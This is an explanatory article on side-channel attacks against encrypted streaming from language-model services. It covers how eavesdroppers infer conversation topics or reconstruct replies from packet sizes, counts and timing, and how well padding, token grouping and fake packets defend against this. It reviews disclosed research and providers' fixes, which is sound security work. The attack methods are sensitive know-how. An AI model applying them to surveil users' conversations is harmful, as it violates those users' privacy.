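Nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering. Someone monitoring a real network would encounter the topic far less often, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 5% to 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would miss most of the target conversations but flag no others.

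The researchers warn that this is an extrapolation and should be read conservatively. The arithmetic shows why. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One mistake in 2,340 is equivalent to about 4.3 in 10,000. At 10% recall, that single mistake would reduce the projected precision from 100% to

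0.1 / (0.1 + 4.3) = 2.3%

and 2.3% is a figure that appears repeatedly in the study's results. A projection of 100% thus means that the classifier made no mistakes in roughly 2,340 attempts. That is too few to rule out a mistake rate of one in 10,000, which would limit precision to 17% at 20% recall.

Other factors favour the eavesdropper. The classifiers kept improving when McDonald and Bar Or collected much more data for one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. They also note that an eavesdropper could watch several conversations by the same person. Suppose one person in 10,000 raises the topic in two conversations, and the eavesdropper waits for both to be flagged. With 10% recall and one false alarm per 2,340 unrelated conversations, precision would rise from 2.3% to about 85% if the false alarms were independent. In practice they probably wouldn't be, because someone who asks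 a tax law question that is wrongly flagged may well ask another like it.

### The 2025 fixes

McDonald and Bar Or tested models hosted by 11 companies. They began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. They report fixes at only four companies: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft Azure in October. All the main results predate these fixes. Other providers declined to act, giving various reasons, and several never answered. The researchers don't name either group.

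OpenAI's fix was the random "obfuscation" field that Azure later copied. Microsoft describes Mistral's new "p" field as having a similar effect.

The obfuscation field is also on by default in OpenAI's older interface for developers, Chat Completions, according to LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions*.

Zhang and colleagues described OpenAI's API as unpadded in October 2025, although OpenAI had fixed this in August. They may have recorded their traffic before then.

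### How much the padding helped

To test the new padding, McDonald and Bar Or made fresh recordings of GPT-4o mini on Azure with the obfuscation field on and off. The classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Although the drop looks small, they concluded that the attack was probably no longer practical with current techniques.

The two findings are compatible because the score comes from a test in which the topic was common. In the main experiment, the same model without padding had a best score of 93.4%, close to the padded result, but its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%. An eavesdropper would have missed nine out of ten target conversations, and only about one in 43 flagged conversations would have been on the target topic. Five models in the main experiment scored between 89% and 94%, and none had a projected precision above 2.3% at that recall.

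The comparison is still loose. McDonald and Bar Or don't give a projected precision for the padded traffic. The unpadded score also varied a lot between recordings. The type of classifier that scored 97.5% in the padding test had scored only 91.3% on the same model in the main experiment, a difference larger than the effect of the padding. Their conclusion is plausible, but a test with far more unrelated conversations would support it better.

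### Why random padding leaves a signal

Random padding changes the size of each message, but an eavesdropper can still count the messages and see when they arrive. If each message carries one token, the count is the number of tokens in the reply. McDonald and Bar Or used an average of 4.52 characters per token, so 220 messages would suggest a reply of about 1,000 characters.

The random amounts also partly cancel out when the eavesdropper adds them up. Take the server from the earlier example, which adds an average of 15.5 characters to each token. If *S* is the combined size of all *n* messages and *h* is again the fixed overhead, then

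length of reply ≈ S − n(h + 15.5)

The typical error in estimating the length of n tokens is about 9.2 × √n characters. For a single token, that is about 9 characters, which is longer than most tokens, so the estimate is useless. For a reply of 220 tokens, the error is about 137 characters, or 14% of the text. Padding can therefore hide the lengths of individual words while still letting an observer estimate the length of the whole reply fairly well.

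Timing is more useful to an attacker for some models than for others. Classifiers given only the timing scored between 77% and 82% for GPT-4o mini on Azure, but between 53% and 64% for Mistral Large. Azure was therefore a relatively hard case for padding, which may work better on services whose timing reveals less. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on only one model.

### Grouping and fake messages

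Grouping tokens leaves fewer sizes and gaps to measure. McDonald and Bar Or simulated it by merging recorded messages, and groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an exception they could not explain. With groups of five, the attack's score against it fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

The services that already grouped their tokens had mixed results:

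| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best score | Projected precision at 5% recall | At 10% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

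The attack generally scored lower against models that sent tokens in larger groups, but Amazon's model was among the hardest to attack even though it apparently sent tokens one at a time. Something other than grouping must have protected it, and the study does not establish what.

The researchers also simulated sending fake messages at random intervals. The text still arrives promptly, but traffic typically doubles or triples. The score based on sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and only from 98.2% to 93.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In a similar simulation by Zhang and colleagues, fake packets that increased the total by 20% reduced accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points. Doubling the total reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

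McDonald and Bar Or tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well padding and grouping work together. Zhang and colleagues observed that combination on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites.

### When a model produces several tokens at once

Even if every token were padded to the same length, a message with three tokens would be larger than a message with one. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference can be used to identify a question when the service uses speculative decoding.

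Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller model or a simple lookup guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. The server can send several tokens together if the guesses are right, but sends only one if the first guess is wrong. The number of tokens sent at each step therefore depends on how predictable the text is at that point, and the pattern is similar each time the model answers the same question.

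The researchers recorded answers to 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to identify the question from the pattern of packet sizes. When the model was set to choose its words fairly predictably, the classifier was right 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing.

The researchers padded every token to the same size. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 50% for one method and stayed at about 80% for another. With more random word choice, accuracy fell to about 20% and 30% for the two methods.

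Adding random padding to the whole packet worked better because it also obscured the count. With up to 48 extra bytes per packet, accuracy for the same two methods fell to around 5% or less. A third method, which looks up its guesses in a store of earlier conversations, was harder to protect, and the classifier still identified 27% of the questions in the main set.

Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues calculate that this makes the content 230 times as large, but they count only the text, not the labels sent with it. With the 91 bytes of overhead in Cloudflare's Portugal example, the whole packet would still be about 12 times as large.

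This attack works best when the eavesdropper knows the exact questions in advance. When the researchers reworded them, accuracy on unpadded replies fell to between 19% and 40%. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the symptoms overlapped. The classifier was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks from the list.

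In a test on a server more than 1,500 miles away, packet sizes identified 77.6% of the questions, while the gaps between packets identified 14.4%, or 6.4% under simulated heavy load. Network delays may therefore limit what an eavesdropper can learn once the sizes are well hidden.

### Recovering conversations from partly defended services

NetEcho, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to recover both the question and the reply. The eavesdropper first uses the same application as the victim to collect thousands of sample conversations and their traffic. The system then finds samples whose traffic resembles the victim's. Language models use those samples to write a reply that fits the observed lengths, and then guess the question.

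The researchers did not attack the padded chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested APIs, DeepSeek's unpadded chatbot and applications that lose their provider's protection when they stream the text again to the user. In their first experiment, a classifier had to choose among ten diseases or ten types of legal clause:

| Service | Sizes an eavesdropper could see | Accuracy with sizes, medical / legal | Accuracy from token counts alone, medical / legal |
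|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Single tokens | 98.2% / 92.9% | 73.3% / 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | Groups of one to three tokens | 93.7% / 88.7% | 72.6% / 53.8% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | Mostly pairs of tokens | 73.0% / 80.7% | 11.0% / 10.1% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | Single tokens | 92.0% / 89.2% | 11.2% / 10.5% |

The token counts record how many tokens arrived together, much like the signal that Wei and colleagues studied. DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens at once, so its counts revealed a good deal. An attack using only GPT-4o's counts did no better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues simulated padding, accuracy fell to the level achieved with the counts alone. By that measure, padding would have protected GPT-4o almost completely but left DeepSeek exposed.

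Zhang and colleagues' result seems more favourable to padding than Microsoft's, in which the classifier still scored 92.9% on GPT-4o mini, but the tests differed. In Microsoft's test, McDonald and Bar Or gave their classifier the exact gaps between messages and trained it to separate one topic from everything else. Zhang and colleagues used only the token counts and trained their classifier to distinguish ten similar conversations.

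NetEcho's 95% success rate is a poor measure of how much text it recovered, since the sample replies it started from were already very similar in meaning to the victim's. Comparing characters is a stricter test. For medical replies from the chatbot built on a GPT model, character similarity to the victim's text rose from 0.32 in the samples to 0.85 in the reconstruction. Through OpenAI's API, where tokens travelled in pairs, it reached only 0.47. The reconstructed medical questions were barely closer in meaning to the originals than the samples were, because the questions all followed the same format. NetEcho recovered detailed wording in some cases, but mainly when the length of each token was visible.

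*SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the 2024 attack as ineffective under current conditions because of padding and grouping, and NetEcho as dependent on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law.

### What stronger protection would cost

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used unprotected traffic to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as coding or summarizing, with 76.7% accuracy. They ran open models on their own server, so the result doesn't show how well commercial providers' padding works. They also used only 60 different prompts, repeated many times.

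Hiding everything would require sending messages of equal size at a constant rate, even when there is no text to send. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth for constant-rate schemes at over 100% and argues that a system designed for efficiency can't eliminate leakage. Defences that use less bandwidth usually disguise one feature of the traffic, and *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes how attackers have defeated several of them by using the features left exposed.

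*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) reports how well defences work and how much data they add for traffic between AI agents, which may differ from chatbot replies. Without a defence, a classifier scored 0.99, compared with 0.17 for guessing. Rounding messages up to a few standard sizes increased the data sent by half and left the score at 0.99. Sending traffic at a constant rate reduced the score to 0.23 but required 16 times as much data.
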